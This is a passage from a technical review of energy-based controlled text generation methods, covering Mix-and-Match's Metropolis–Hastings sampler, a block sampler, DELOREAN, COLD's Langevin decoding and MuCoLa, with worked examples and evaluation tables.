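As an invented example, suppose the masked word in "The food was bad" gets a probability of 0.20 for "good" and 0.05 for "bad", and the version with "good" has a total energy 1 lower. The program accepts a change to "good" with probability 2.72 × 0.05 / 0.20 = 0.68, and always accepts the reverse change. Each visit to this position therefore turns "bad" into "good" with probability 0.20 × 0.68 = 0.136 and "good" into "bad" with probability 0.05. In the long run, "good" is 2.7 times as common as "bad", as an energy difference of 1 requires.

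In the preprint by Mireshghallah and colleagues, this formula has q(new) in both the numerator and the denominator. The two would cancel and leave only the energy difference. In the example, "good" would then be about 11 times as common as "bad", because the rule would count BERT's preference for "good" twice. This looks like a misprint, since the paper's explanation in words matches the correct rule, and Goyal and colleagues print it correctly, as does Ou.

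Multiplying the proposal probability by the acceptance probability shows how often a visit to a position makes a given change:

probability of the change = min{ q(new), exp(E(X) − E(X′)) × q(old) }

The probability of changing to a new word cannot exceed q(new), the probability that BERT proposes it, however much the word lowers the energy. A heavier constraint weight therefore helps the chain keep a useful word once BERT has proposed it, but doesn't make BERT more likely to propose it.

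Accepting every word that BERT proposes would be simpler, and it would be valid Gibbs sampling if BERT's probabilities were the true conditional probabilities of some distribution over texts, but Goyal and colleagues show that they need not be. In their two-position example, the model for the first position copies the second token 99 per cent of the time, while the model for the second ignores the first token and gives its two options equal probability. No joint distribution fits both, because if the first token depends on the second, the second must also depend on the first. In their tests of generation without a prompt, accepting every proposal gave text with a GPT-2 perplexity of 296, against 125 with the acceptance test. Raters still gave the better text only 2.45 out of 4 for fluency, so BERT's energy is a mediocre guide to good prose even before any constraint is added.

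The acceptance test also makes the chain slow. Only about one step in ten changed the text. In translation, the program accepted around 90 per cent of proposals, but most of them put back the word already there. Lowering the temperature of BERT's proposals made the text more fluent but led to even fewer changes.

### Changing the weights on Yelp reviews

The clearest evidence about weights comes from a test in which the system had to reverse the sentiment of 1,000 sentences from Yelp reviews, half positive and half negative. Mireshghallah and colleagues tried the following combinations, where BLEU measures overlap in word sequences with human-written rewrites.

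| Classifier, BERT and Hamming weights | Internal classifier | External classifier | Perplexity | Tokens changed | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0 | 99.0% | 84.5% | 3,825 | 8.4 | 1.12 |
| 1, 0, 1 | 81.7% | 67.4% | 1,612 | 5.3 | 4.77 |
| 0, 1, 0 | 24.7% | 29.3% | 101 | 5.9 | 3.77 |
| 0, 1, 50 | 4.3% | 5.0% | 110 | 0.002 | 23.60 |
| 100, 1, 0 | 99.2% | 96.5% | 143 | 7.1 | 2.89 |
| 100, 1, 25 | 97.5% | 90.0% | 164 | 2.8 | 15.75 |
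| 100, 1, 50 | 94.7% | 82.85% | 192 | 1.8 | 19.71 |

With the classifier as the only energy term, the output is gibberish, though both classifiers usually assign it the requested sentiment. BERT still proposes every word, but the acceptance rule divides out its proposal probabilities, so without a fluency term nothing keeps the text grammatical. The perplexity of 3,825 suggests that the code used the correct acceptance rule, because the misprinted one would have kept some of BERT's influence.

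Adding the fluency term lowers perplexity to 143 and raises external accuracy to 96.5 per cent, the best in the table. But BLEU is only 2.89 and seven tokens change per sentence, so the system appears to have mostly written new sentences with the right sentiment. Only the Hamming term keeps the output close to the source, and it somewhat weakens both sentiment and fluency. Doubling its weight from 25 to 50 lowers external accuracy from 90.0 to 82.85 per cent and raises BLEU from 15.75 to 19.71.

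The energy formula roughly explains why. At α = 100 and β = 50, changing one more word adds 50 to the energy, so, ignoring fluency, the change lowers the total energy only if it multiplies the classifier's probability by more than exp(0.5), or about 1.65. No single extra change can do this once the probability is above 0.61. At β = 25, the required factor falls to 1.28, and an extra change can still lower the energy until the probability reaches 0.78. With the heavier Hamming weight, the sampler can therefore settle on sentences that are only just positive.

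BLEU overstates how well the heavier weight works. A system that leaves nearly every sentence untouched scores 23.60, higher than any version that changes the sentiment, because the human rewrites share many words with their sources. Part of the rise from 15.75 to 19.71 therefore comes from changing less of the text. Two earlier systems trained for this kind of rewriting scored 17.00 and 18.67, with external accuracies of about 80 per cent, so the version with β = 50 beats both on BLEU and accuracy. Its perplexity is similar to theirs, at 192 against 172 and 201.

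The almost unchanged sentences have a perplexity of 110, which is probably close to that of the sources. Changing fewer than two words per sentence therefore raised it to 192. Some of that increase is unavoidable, since the human rewrites have a perplexity of 170. In one of the printed samples, "it is a cool place" becomes "it is a stupid place", which is grammatical and meets the constraint, but a reviewer would be unlikely to write it.

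Mireshghallah and colleagues describe finding the weights as simple because the trade-offs are clear. Their results clearly show the direction of each trade-off but give less evidence of where a good balance lies, since the experiment covers three Hamming weights at a classifier weight of 100 and no classifier weights between 1 and 100.

### Why the two classifiers disagree

When the system continued prompts such as "the lake" or "the chicken", its accuracy at 12 tokens was 94.3 per cent on the internal classifier but only 65.1 per cent on the external one, where guessing would score about 50. The system may have exploited the internal classifier's mistakes. It is also possible that the two classifiers learned from different data and disagree about unfamiliar text, whether a person or a machine wrote it.

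Both are BERT models trained on Yelp reviews. The internal one used the training half of the single-sentence dataset. According to TextAttack's model card, the external one was trained on another Yelp collection, with texts of up to 256 tokens, and reached 97 per cent accuracy on its evaluation set. Neither was trained on text like "the country is noted for attracting a quarter-million tourists", one of the system's positive continuations.

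The Yelp results suggest that the difference in training data matters more. With a classifier weight of 100 and no Hamming term, the sampler was more likely to exploit the internal classifier than in the prompt experiment, where the weight was 40. Yet the gap between the internal and external classifiers was only 2.7 points. On the human rewrites, the external classifier's score was slightly higher than the internal one's, at 85.6 against 83.7 per cent. The two classifiers mostly agree on fluent review sentences but diverge on gibberish (by 14.5 points) and on sentences about lakes and countries.

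Exploitation probably still accounts for some of the loss, since PPLM's continuations of the same prompts lost only about half as much. The paper does not include the obvious test of putting the external classifier in the energy and judging the output with the internal one.

An external classifier can also be unreliable. The one that Mireshghallah and colleagues chose for the formality task classified only 9.4 per cent of the human-written formal sentences as formal. Mix-and-Match scored higher, at 19 to 23 per cent, but a score from this classifier is weak evidence of how formal its sentences were.

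### Counting verbs

Another set of experiments shows more directly that the sampler produces text that does well on the score it is given, which may not measure what the user cares about. The task was to rewrite story sentences to raise or lower a character's agency, meaning how active the character seems, for instance by replacing "wanted" with "decides". The researchers compared a classifier trained to predict agency with a count of verbs from an agency lexicon. All versions in the table also include the BERT and Hamming terms.

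| Constraint term | Tokens the sampler may change | Internal classifier | Lexicon accuracy | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier | The verb | 81.1% | 70.8% | 239 |
| Verb count | The verb | 32.4% | 64.8% | 193 |
| Both | The verb | 77.2% | 77.3% | 249 |
| Classifier | All | 96.5% | 69.0% | 211 |
| Verb count | All | 23.1% | 86.0% | 232 |
| Both | All | 90.2% | 89.4% | 262 |

With only the classifier in the energy, letting the sampler change every token raised the classifier's score by 15 points and barely changed lexicon accuracy. With only the verb count, lexicon accuracy rose by 21 points while the classifier's score fell. Using both terms gave high scores on both measures, but also the highest perplexity and the most changed tokens, 2.45 per sentence.

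PowerTransformer, a system trained for this task, reached a lexicon accuracy of 85.0 per cent, and Mix-and-Match with both terms scores higher. The comparison is not quite fair, because the verb count uses the same lexicon as the test. Mireshghallah and colleagues present this as an advantage of building the energy directly on the measure that matters. That is reasonable if the lexicon captures what the user wants, but one printed revision changes "whitney is going to fail her test" to "whitney is set to get her test", which loses the original meaning.

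### Longer texts

Crowd workers judged Mix-and-Match more fluent than PPLM in 71.1 per cent of pairs at 12 tokens, 62.9 per cent at 20 and 46.7 per cent at 50. Its lead on sentiment, measured by an external classifier, stayed at 7 to 8 points, so the decline was in writing quality.

Mix-and-Match's lead on short texts may come partly from how the texts end. PPLM writes from left to right and stops at the token limit, so its printed samples break off mid-sentence or even mid-word, as in "swimming, diving and snorke". Mix-and-Match knows the length in advance, and its samples end with a full stop. A missing ending spoils a larger share of a 12-token text than of a 50-token one. The workers' ratings don't separate this effect from a real weakness of Mix-and-Match on longer texts.

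Such a weakness is likely because a long text has more words that must fit together, and the sampler can revise only one at a time. Qin and colleagues later tried Mix-and-Match on rewriting the endings of short stories. It did so much worse than the other systems on automatic measures that they left it out of their human evaluation.

Longer texts also take more computation. Scoring a 20-token text takes 20 runs of BERT, one for each masked position, and 15 sweeps produce about 300 candidates, so generating one text takes about 6,000 runs. At 50 tokens it takes about 37,500, because the number of runs grows with the square of the length when the number of sweeps is fixed. The running time was still acceptable at 20 tokens, at 8 seconds per text, compared with 16 for PPLM and 0.4 for FUDGE.

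### Proposing whole rewrites

Single-token changes can also leave the chain stuck. *A Block Metropolis-Hastings Sampler for Controllable Energy-based Text Generation* (Forristal, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of turning "How are you?" into "How art thou?". The chain has to pass through "How art you?" or "How are thou?", both ungrammatical. If the first of these had an energy 8 higher than the original, the sampler would produce it less than once in every 3,000 visits to the verb. BERT learned mostly from modern English and may propose "art" even less often than that. Masking also destroys information, since BERT is unlikely to guess a character's name once the program hides it.

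Goyal and colleagues had already tried masking several tokens at once, many at the start of a run and fewer later. This raised the share of steps that changed the text from about 9 to 20 per cent in open-ended generation and from 12 to 41 per cent in translation. The block sampler of Forristal and colleagues gets its proposals from Flan-T5-XXL, a much larger language model than BERT. At each step it prompts the model to rewrite the whole sentence in the target style, then accepts or rejects the result. A rewrite can change several words together and alter the sentence's length.

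The energy has only a style classifier and a BERTScore term. According to the paper, a fluency term was unnecessary because nearly all of Flan-T5's rewrites were fluent. The proposal model therefore keeps the text fluent, which was the role of the fluency weight in Mix-and-Match. The researchers still tuned the weights by hand. They chose weights that gave the two terms equal average size on the Shakespeare test set, then doubled the classifier's weight for formal rewriting because too few sentences had changed style.

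The test of the sampler itself used the language model LLaMA-7B's paraphrases of one 13-token sentence as the target, because exact samples were available. After 10 proposals, the average energy of the block sampler's outputs was closer to that of exact samples than Mix-and-Match's was after 130. The block sampler therefore needed far fewer runs of the target model, though this count excludes the compute used by Flan-T5, and the test covers only one short sentence.

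The style-transfer experiments used 100 sentences for Shakespeare and 300 for formality. The combined score is the average similarity to a human rewrite, counting an output as 0 unless it is both fluent and in the right style. The last column shows a simpler method, which draws 10 or 100 rewrites from Flan-T5 and keeps the one with the lowest energy.

| Direction | Style accuracy: Mix-and-Match | Style accuracy: block sampler | Combined score: Mix-and-Match | Combined score: block sampler | Combined score: best of many rewrites |
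|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modern to Shakespearean | 24% | 90% | 0.051 | 0.286 | 0.245 |
| Shakespearean to modern | 47% | 97% | 0.151 | 0.320 | 0.329 |
| Informal to formal | 8% | 91% | 0.032 | 0.504 | 0.408 |
| Formal to informal | 95% | 91% | 0.266 | 0.382 | 0.385 |

The block sampler beats Mix-and-Match in every direction on the combined score. Most of that improvement seems to come from the better proposal model, since choosing among Flan-T5's rewrites does about as well as the block sampler in two directions and achieves most of the improvement in the others. Repeated editing helps most in the two harder directions, towards Shakespearean and formal English.

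These accuracies come from the same classifiers that Forristal and colleagues put in the energy, so they are internal scores, with the weakness that the Mix-and-Match experiments exposed. The fluency scores should also be treated with caution, because the model they name as their fluency classifier is a formality classifier, the same one that had failed to recognise human-written formal sentences.

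With the block sampler, the chain is also no longer guaranteed to converge exactly to the distribution that the energy defines, as it would be under Metropolis–Hastings. The correct acceptance rule uses the probability that Flan-T5 would turn the rewrite back into the original sentence. The researchers replaced this with the probability that Flan-T5 would leave the original unchanged, because it copied sentences often enough to slow the chain down. Their version accepts more rewrites. They then ran ten chains per sentence and kept the output with the lowest energy, which is a form of optimisation.

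*Reasoning with Sampling* (2025) falls between methods that change single words and methods that rewrite the whole text. Its sampler picks a random position, has a language model rewrite the text from that point on, and applies the acceptance test to the result.

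## COLD: Langevin dynamics on soft sequences

COLD (Constrained Decoding with Langevin Dynamics) updates every position of a text at once by following the gradient of the energy and adding noise, whereas Mix-and-Match changes one token at a time and uses no gradients. Qin and colleagues, who introduced COLD, ran it on the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 XL without retraining the model, and the sampler controlled only 10 or 20 tokens of each output. The results are therefore little evidence of how COLD would perform on whole paragraphs or with much larger models.

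Qin and colleagues tested COLD on three tasks. In story bridging, the system receives the first and last sentences of a story and writes what happened in between. In an example from their poster, "Joe decided to join a social club" would connect "Joe lived a lonely life" to "He was much happier now that he has companions". In story rewriting, the beginning of a story changes and the system adapts the ending with as few edits as possible. If a law student becomes a medical student, the law firm in the ending should become a medical practice. The third task is to write a sentence that contains a given set of keywords.

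### DELOREAN, the forerunner

Two years earlier, Qin, Shwartz and colleagues (2020), in *Back to the Future*, had tackled the first two tasks with a system called DELOREAN. It also works on a soft sequence, which it initialises with GPT-2's own continuation of the story's beginning. It then alternates between two passes. The backward pass computes a loss, such as how improbable the last sentence is after the current draft, and takes gradient steps on the draft's scores to reduce it. In the forward pass, GPT-2 reads the draft from left to right and produces fresh scores for each position. DELOREAN mixes the two sets:

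new scores = γ × forward scores + (1 − γ) × backward scores

For story bridging, DELOREAN used a γ of 0.88 and ran 20 rounds, each with 20 gradient steps of size 0.0003. Unlike COLD, it adds no noise to the scores and has no single energy that covers both fluency and the constraint. The balance between the two depends jointly on γ, the step size and the number of gradient steps, and no formula describes which texts the procedure should favour.

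That balance was difficult to achieve in story rewriting. Human raters gave DELOREAN's endings 1.66 for coherence with the new beginning and 1.54 for closeness to the original ending. Ordinary GPT-2 continuations, ranked for coherence, scored 1.8 and 1.25. A version of GPT-2 fine-tuned to reconstruct endings copied the original word for word in 84 per cent of cases and scored 1.23 for coherence.

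DELOREAN measured closeness by comparing the tokens of the draft and the original position by position, so inserting one word near the start misaligns every token after it. COLD uses a more flexible comparison and combines fluency and the other requirements in one energy.

### The four terms

In the formulas below, ỹ is the soft sequence and qₜ(v) is the softmax probability of token v at position t.

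Because a higher score f is better in the convention of Qin and colleagues, the energy is

E(ỹ) = −(λ₁f₁(ỹ) + λ₂f₂(ỹ) + …)

The COLD paper omits the minus sign from its overview figure and from the energies it prints for the three tasks. Qin's (2023) doctoral dissertation, *Constrained, Causal, and Knowledge-Grounded Reasoning for Neural Language Generation*, repeats the omission in a figure caption. Taken literally, the formulas without it would steer the sampler towards text that fails every requirement. The formulas here keep the sign.

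**Forward fluency** compares the soft sequence with the predictions of GPT-2:

f_forward(ỹ) = sum over all t and v of p(v | ỹ₁, …, ỹₜ₋₁) × log qₜ(v)

Here p is GPT-2's next-token distribution when its input is the earlier positions, each represented as a blend of embeddings. In the bridging and rewriting tasks, the input also includes the beginning of the story. The inner sum is minus the cross-entropy between p and qₜ, and it is highest when qₜ equals p.

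This differs from the usual fluency term, which is the negative log-probability of a text. Suppose only two tokens are possible at some position, and GPT-2 gives them probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3. The usual energy would be 0.36 for the first token and 1.20 for the second. COLD's term gives an energy of 0.61 to a 70–30 blend, 1.39 to a position that is 99 per cent the first token, and 3.23 to one that is 99 per cent the second. The energy is therefore lowest when the blend matches GPT-2's probabilities, and committing to either token raises it.

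**Reverse fluency** has the same form but uses a right-to-left language model, which predicts each token from those that follow it. In story bridging, this model conditions on the last sentence, so it gives higher scores to bridges that lead into that sentence. An energy can combine the left-to-right and right-to-left models by adding their scores, but beam search and nucleus sampling have no simple way to combine them.

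**Future-token prediction** rewards a draft after which GPT-2 would expect the fixed text x on the right:

f_future(ỹ) = log p(x₁ | ỹ) + log p(x₂ | ỹ, x₁) + … + log p(xₖ | ỹ, x₁, …, xₖ₋₁)

In "The __ has eight legs", the gradient of this term passes back through the network from "has eight legs" to the blank and raises the scores of words such as "spider".

**N-gram similarity** rewards runs of words that also occur in a reference text. COLD takes the function from Liu, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Don't Take It Literally*, who designed it as a training loss. The probability that a reference n-gram r₁…rₙ starts at position s of the soft sequence is

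g(s) = qₛ(r₁) × qₛ₊₁(r₂) × … × qₛ₊ₙ₋₁(rₙ)

The score for that n-gram is a weighted average over all possible starting positions:

score = w(1) log g(1) + w(2) log g(2) + …

COLD's term combines these scores over the n-grams of the reference. The weights w add up to 1 and are larger where the n-gram is already probable. They include a random element so that the first promising position does not always get the largest weight.

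The weights matter because a keyword needs to appear only once. Suppose "soap" has a probability of 0.6 at the third of ten positions and 0.01 at the others. Equal weights would give an average log-probability of −4.2, which the sampler could raise by spreading "soap" over the whole sentence. Putting all the weight on the third position gives −0.5. Liu and colleagues warn that equal weighting can make a model assign an n-gram the same probability everywhere, and training then collapses.

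When the reference consists of single words, the term favors text that contains those keywords. It can also favor text that reuses phrases from an original ending, in any position, if the reference consists of word pairs and triples from that ending. It therefore serves as a constraint term in one task and a content term in another.

### Settings for the three tasks

Qin and colleagues chose the weights on development data.

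| Setting | Story bridging | Story rewriting | Keywords |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward fluency | 0.3 | 0.64 | 0.3 |
| Reverse fluency | 0.2 | 0.16 | 0.2 |
| Future-token prediction | about 0.48 | – | 0.45 |
| N-gram similarity | about 0.02 | 0.2 | 0.05 |
| Length of soft sequence | 10 | 20 | 10 |
| Candidates per position (k) | 2 | 5 | 5 |
| Samples per output | 16 | 32 | 16 |

For bridging, the similarity term rewards content words that occur in the last sentence but not in the first. For keywords, the future-token term uses the given words, joined in arbitrary order, as the text to come. This is a crude way to keep the sentence on topic, since a string like "hand sink soap wash" is not a natural continuation.

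The weights for each task add up to 1, but the terms have very different scales. The future-token term sums log-probabilities over every token of the last sentence, while the similarity score from Liu and colleagues is an average over the reference n-grams. A weight of 0.02 against 0.48 therefore does not make similarity 24 times less important. The effect of each weight also depends on the noise.

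### What the noise schedule samples

COLD runs 2,000 updates with a step size of 0.1 and lowers the noise in five stages. Qin and colleagues write the noise as N(0, σ), which leaves open whether σ is the standard deviation or the variance. With η = 0.1, the effective temperature s²/(2η) is five times the noise variance, so the two readings give different results:

| Iterations | σ | T if σ is the standard deviation | T if σ is the variance |
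|---|---|---|---|
| 0–49 | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| 50–499 | 0.5 | 1.25 | 2.5 |
| 500–999 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.5 |
| 1,000–1,499 | 0.05 | 0.0125 | 0.25 |
| 1,500–1,999 | 0.01 | 0.0005 | 0.05 |

A noise variance of 0.2, or a standard deviation of about 0.45, would keep T at 1. On either reading, T is above 1 for the first quarter of the run and below 1 for the rest. These figures apply to the update as printed in the paper, and an implementation that rescales the gradient would have different temperatures.

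According to the paper, the chain converges to the distribution exp(−E)/Z as the number of iterations grows and σ goes to zero. The paper cites *Bayesian Learning via Stochastic Gradient Langevin Dynamics* (Welling and Teh, 2011), but the argument there requires a different schedule, in which the step size and the noise variance shrink together in a fixed ratio. This keeps T at 1 while the error from finite steps disappears. The steps must also shrink slowly enough for their sum to be infinite, or the chain could stop before reaching the probable region.

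COLD keeps its step size at 0.1 while reducing the noise, so the temperature T falls towards zero and the update approaches gradient descent, which does not guarantee that COLD generates texts in proportion to their probability under exp(−E)/Z.

The two-token example shows how cooling affects word choice. GPT-2's probabilities are again 0.7 and 0.3, but the energy now covers one position and contains only the forward fluency term, at its weight of 0.3. For a perfect sampler at temperature T, the probability q of the first token follows a beta distribution with parameters 0.21/T and 0.09/T. At T = 1, most samples lie close to one token or the other, and the first token has the higher score in about 70 per cent of them. Picking the token with the higher score would therefore nearly reproduce GPT-2's own probabilities.

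At T = 0.05, the first token has the higher score in about 86 per cent of samples. At T = 0.0005, q stays within a few points of 0.7, so the first token almost always has the higher score. At this coldest setting, choosing the higher-scoring token therefore almost always gives the model's favourite word instead of a random choice, even though the soft sequence is still a 70–30 blend. It is unclear which case describes COLD's final stage because the meaning of σ is unresolved.

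Cooling also multiplies the effect of every weight. At T = 0.0005, the similarity weight of 0.02 has the same effect as a weight of 40 at T = 1, and the forward fluency weight of 0.3 has the same effect as one of 600.

At the start of the run, the noise is much larger than the fluency gradient. The direct gradient of the forward fluency term on a score is 0.3 × (qₜ(v) − p(v)), which is never larger than 0.3, so it moves the score by at most 0.03 per update. The noise in each of the first 50 updates is about 1. Over the first 500 updates, the noise alone would typically move a score by 13 to 17 units, depending on how σ is read, while the direct gradient could move it back by at most 15. Gradients that pass through the language model add to the fluency gradient, but the first quarter of the run probably mainly scatters the starting points. The remaining 1,500 updates work more like optimisation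 from wherever the scores are by then.

### Top-k filtering

COLD converts the soft sequence into text from left to right, because the highest-scoring tokens often do not fit together. At each position, GPT-2 predicts the k most probable next tokens from the text so far, and COLD picks the one with the highest score in the soft sequence.

With k = 2, as in story bridging, the soft sequence only determines which of GPT-2's top two candidates is used at each position. For ten tokens, this allows at most 1,024 texts out of about 10⁴⁷ possible sequences. This restriction keeps the text fluent whatever the Langevin chain produces, much as good proposals kept the block sampler's rewrites fluent without a fluency term.

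Such a narrow list would often exclude a required word, so in the bridging and keyword tasks Qin and colleagues add the constraint words to the candidates at every position. With three such words and k = 2, the number of possible ten-token texts rises to almost ten million. The constraint words are also the only tokens that can enter the text when GPT-2 assigns them a low probability, so grammatical errors are most likely to occur where they appear.

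The filter also makes the final text deviate from the distribution that the energy defines. The chain adjusts the scores at position 7, for example, to suit the soft tokens at positions 1 to 6. If the filter rejects the intended word at position 3, the later scores still suit that word, and the program does not use the energy to correct them. After the tenth token, GPT-2 completes the sentence without the energy.

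### Coherence against grammar in story bridging

Crowd workers rated bridges for 200 pairs of sentences on five-point scales:

| System | Grammar | Fits the first sentence | Fits the last sentence | Fits both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 continuation of the first sentence | 4.57 | 3.95 | 2.68 | 2.70 |
| DELOREAN | 4.30 | 4.23 | 2.83 | 2.87 |
| COLD | 4.44 | 4.00 | 3.06 | 2.96 |

COLD's bridging sentences fit the last sentence of the story better than the other systems' do, but they are slightly less grammatical than plain GPT-2's. Given "Tim wanted to learn astronomy" and "Tim worked hard in school to become one", DELOREAN wrote "So he bought a telescope", which follows from the first sentence but gives "one" nothing to refer to. COLD wrote "He wanted to become a professional astronomer", so "one" can refer to "astronomer". For a story that begins with a fear of cats and ends with Arnold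 leaving his girlfriend, COLD wrote "He had girlfriend who was a cat lover", which explains the ending well but omits the article before "girlfriend".

Even COLD's average score of 2.96 is only around the middle of the scale. Qin and colleagues suggest that DELOREAN's alternating passes make the two sides of the context hard to balance, which would explain why DELOREAN does best on the first sentence and worse on the last.

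They then removed one term at a time and had workers rate 125 examples:

| Version of COLD | Grammar | Fits the first sentence | Fits the last sentence | Fits both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All terms | 4.17 | 3.96 | 2.88 | 2.83 |
| No n-gram similarity | 4.54 | 3.82 | 2.73 | 2.69 |
| No reverse fluency | 4.35 | 3.97 | 2.84 | 2.80 |
| No future-token prediction | 4.61 | 4.07 | 2.75 | 2.77 |

Removing any term improved the grammar score and lowered the score for fitting both sentences. This was true even of reverse fluency, which is supposed to make the text read better, so a second language model with a different context can evidently compete with the first. Grammar improved most when future-token prediction, the term with the largest weight, was removed. The two fluency terms then make up about 96 per cent of the remaining weight, and the grammar score of 4.61 is close to that of plain GPT-2.

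The similarity term has the smallest weight, but removing it reduces coherence the most, lowering the score for fitting both sentences by 0.14. One likely reason is that its scale differs from that of the other terms. Another is that the filter always allows the content words of the last sentence, so a small rise in their scores may be enough to put one of them into the text. A bridge that mentions the girlfriend, for example, will usually connect better to a sentence about her.

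These differences are small compared with the variation between evaluations. The full system's grammar score was 4.44 in the main comparison, 4.17 in the test of separate terms and 4.38 in a test of the filter, and its overall coherence ranged from 2.83 to 2.96. Comparisons within one table are safer than those across tables, but Qin and colleagues give no error bars and did not run enough random seeds to estimate them. Removing a term raised the grammar score in all three cases, which is fairly convincing. The coherence difference of 0.03 for reverse fluency could easily be chance.

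Changing k shows how much the filter contributes:

| Measure | k = 2 | k = 5 | k = 10 | k = 50 | k = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammar | 4.38 | 4.27 | 4.09 | 3.95 | 3.80 |
| Fits the first sentence | 3.99 | 3.71 | 3.84 | 3.62 | 3.54 |
| Fits the last sentence | 2.88 | 3.04 | 3.09 | 3.07 | 3.03 |
| Fits both | 2.92 | 2.87 | 2.94 | 2.87 | 2.84 |

Grammar falls steadily from 4.38 to 3.80 as k, the number of candidates, increases and gives the soft sequence more freedom. This 0.58 drop exceeds the change from removing any energy term. The fit with the last sentence improves up to k = 10 and then levels off. The paper says that overall coherence also generally improves with a larger k, but the last row shows no clear trend. Raising k from 2 to 10 mainly improves the fit with the ending while worsening grammar and the fit with the beginning.

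The fluency terms in the energy therefore do not keep the text grammatical by themselves, even with half of the total weight. Raising their weights might make COLD's output more grammatical, but the effect of lowering k is better documented. A small k also limits how much any constraint can influence the wording.

### Keywords

The keyword test used word sets from CommonGen, a collection of everyday concepts, and required exact forms, so "wrote" did not count for "write". COLD included 94.5 per cent of the required words, and its sentences had a perplexity of 54.98. NeuroLogic, a version of beam search designed for word constraints, included 91.0 per cent at a perplexity of 28.61. COLD did better on coverage and fluency than TSMH, which combines Metropolis–Hastings with tree search over tokens.

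Qin and colleagues describe COLD's language as slightly less fluent than NeuroLogic's, although its perplexity is almost twice as high. Unusual required words can raise perplexity without making a sentence worse, but they explain little of this difference because NeuroLogic had to include the same words. If misses were independent, COLD would include all four keywords of a four-keyword set in about 80 per cent of sentences, and NeuroLogic in about 69 per cent.

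The coverage figure doesn't measure whether the keywords form a sensible scene. Given "hand", "sink", "soap" and "wash", COLD generated "The sink soap is a hand wash soap made from natural ingredients", and NeuroLogic generated "I hand wash my clothes in the sink, soap and water". Both sentences contain all four words. COLD's is grammatical but strings the keywords into compound nouns and describes no one washing anything, while NeuroLogic's describes a familiar scene with an awkward ending. COLD's similarity term rewards the presence of each word, but no term in its energy directly measures whether the words make sense together.

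The comparison also does not isolate the effect of Langevin dynamics, because the filter allows the keywords at every position and may account for some of COLD's coverage. A test with the same energy but no keywords in the candidate lists would separate the two effects.

### Rewriting story endings

In the story-rewriting task, COLD used only the first sentence of each original ending because longer endings took too much computation. In one original story, Tom always beat Peyton at football, and "Peyton never gave up and kept practicing". In the changed version, Peyton wins. DELOREAN and plain GPT-2 both wrote "Tom was a great quarterback". COLD wrote "Tom never gave up and never gave in", which reuses "never gave up" from the original but applies it to Tom, who now loses.

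Human raters found COLD's endings considerably more coherent than DELOREAN's and about equally close to the originals. In an earlier draft, Qin and colleagues also measured how closely each system's edits matched those of a human rewriter. COLD scored 56.84, DELOREAN 52.90 and plain GPT-2 50.56. All three scored nearly the same on similarity in meaning to the human version.

Mix-and-Match barely rewrote the endings. Its overlap score with the original was about 85, and its coherence with the new beginning was low. Qin and colleagues attribute this to single-token changes, which leave the chain stuck near its starting text. That is plausible, because Mix-and-Match accepts few proposals and many words must change together when a story changes direction. But a heavy content weight produces the same symptom. On the Yelp reviews, Mix-and-Match left nearly every sentence untouched when there was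 no classifier to counteract the Hamming term. Showing that the sampler is the cause would require running both methods on the same energy, or at least trying several weights for Mix-and-Match.

### Choosing the best of 16 or 32 samples

COLD generates several candidate texts and selects one by perplexity. In the bridging task, it generates 16 candidates for each pair of sentences and keeps the five that give the whole story the lowest perplexity under GPT-2. From these five, it picks the one with the lowest perplexity for the bridge and last sentence together. For rewriting, it generates 32 endings and picks the one with the lowest joint perplexity for the new beginning and the ending.

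Selecting the best of many samples can hide how unreliable the sampler is. If only one sample in ten is good, 16 independent samples contain at least one good text 81 per cent of the time, and 32 do so 97 per cent of the time. The benefit depends on the samples being different and on the ranking picking out the good one. The noisy start of each run helps make the samples different by sending the chains towards different minima. In effect, COLD optimises from many random starting points and compares the results.

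The ranking also catches sentences that the filter has damaged, which the energy cannot do because it scores blends of words rather than finished ones. The ranking uses perplexity, so it favours predictable text. In the rewriting task it does not measure closeness to the original ending, so that closeness has to come from the energy and survive the filter.

DELOREAN's experiments suggest that selection can matter a lot. *Back to the Future* calls ranking essential to good results and also applied the same ranking to 20 ordinary GPT-2 continuations. On a scale from 0 to 1, ranking raised the continuations' coherence with both story sentences from 0.108 to 0.236, while DELOREAN with ranking reached 0.297. Ranking alone therefore achieved about two thirds of the improvement over unranked GPT-2, without any gradient steps. COLD's bridging comparison has no score for ranked GPT-2 continuations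 or for COLD's samples before selection, so the contribution of Langevin dynamics itself remains uncertain.

Selection is also hard to reproduce. Ecosyste.ms' copy of *Code for "COLD Decoding"*, last updated in June 2022, lists commands for the three tasks but has only the placeholder "will add soon" for ranking.

COLD is also slow. On one graphics processor, it took 33.6 seconds per sample for story rewriting with GPT-2 XL, and 22.7 seconds with the 355-million-parameter GPT-2. Mix-and-Match took 33.5 seconds with a BERT model about the same size as the smaller GPT-2, so using gradients saved roughly a third of the time. Generating 32 samples to produce one rewritten sentence takes about 18 minutes with GPT-2 XL.

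## MuCoLa: Langevin dynamics on word embeddings with adaptive weights

COLD needs hand-tuned weights and a soft sequence with more than 50,000 scores for every token. MuCoLa (Kumar et al., 2022) instead runs Langevin dynamics on token embeddings and adjusts the constraint weights during the run. The user sets a threshold for each constraint, such as a toxicity probability below 0.01, and the program looks for weights that meet it. Most experiments used GPT-2 Large or GPT-2 XL to generate 12 to 50 tokens.

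### From vocabulary-size vectors to embeddings

The thresholds come from MuCoCO, an earlier system that *Controlled Text Generation as Continuous Optimization with Multiple Constraints* (Kumar, Malmi and colleagues, 2021) applied to translation and style transfer. MuCoCO stores a probability for every vocabulary item at every position. On each of its 100 steps, it feeds the most probable token at each position to the language model and the classifiers, then uses their gradients to update the stored probabilities. It adds no noise, so it is an optimiser that returns one text. MuCoCO took 90 minutes to generate about 1,200 sentences, compared with 20 minutes for FUDGE. The paper suggested optimising embeddings instead of probabilities to save memory.

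MuCoLa does this and adds the Langevin noise. An embedding in GPT-2 Large has 1,280 coordinates, so a 20-token text has 25,600. With one classifier in the energy and a 24-gigabyte graphics card, Kumar and colleagues could generate 500 tokens using embeddings but only 20 using vocabulary-size vectors. This test measured only whether the program ran out of memory, not the quality of the text.

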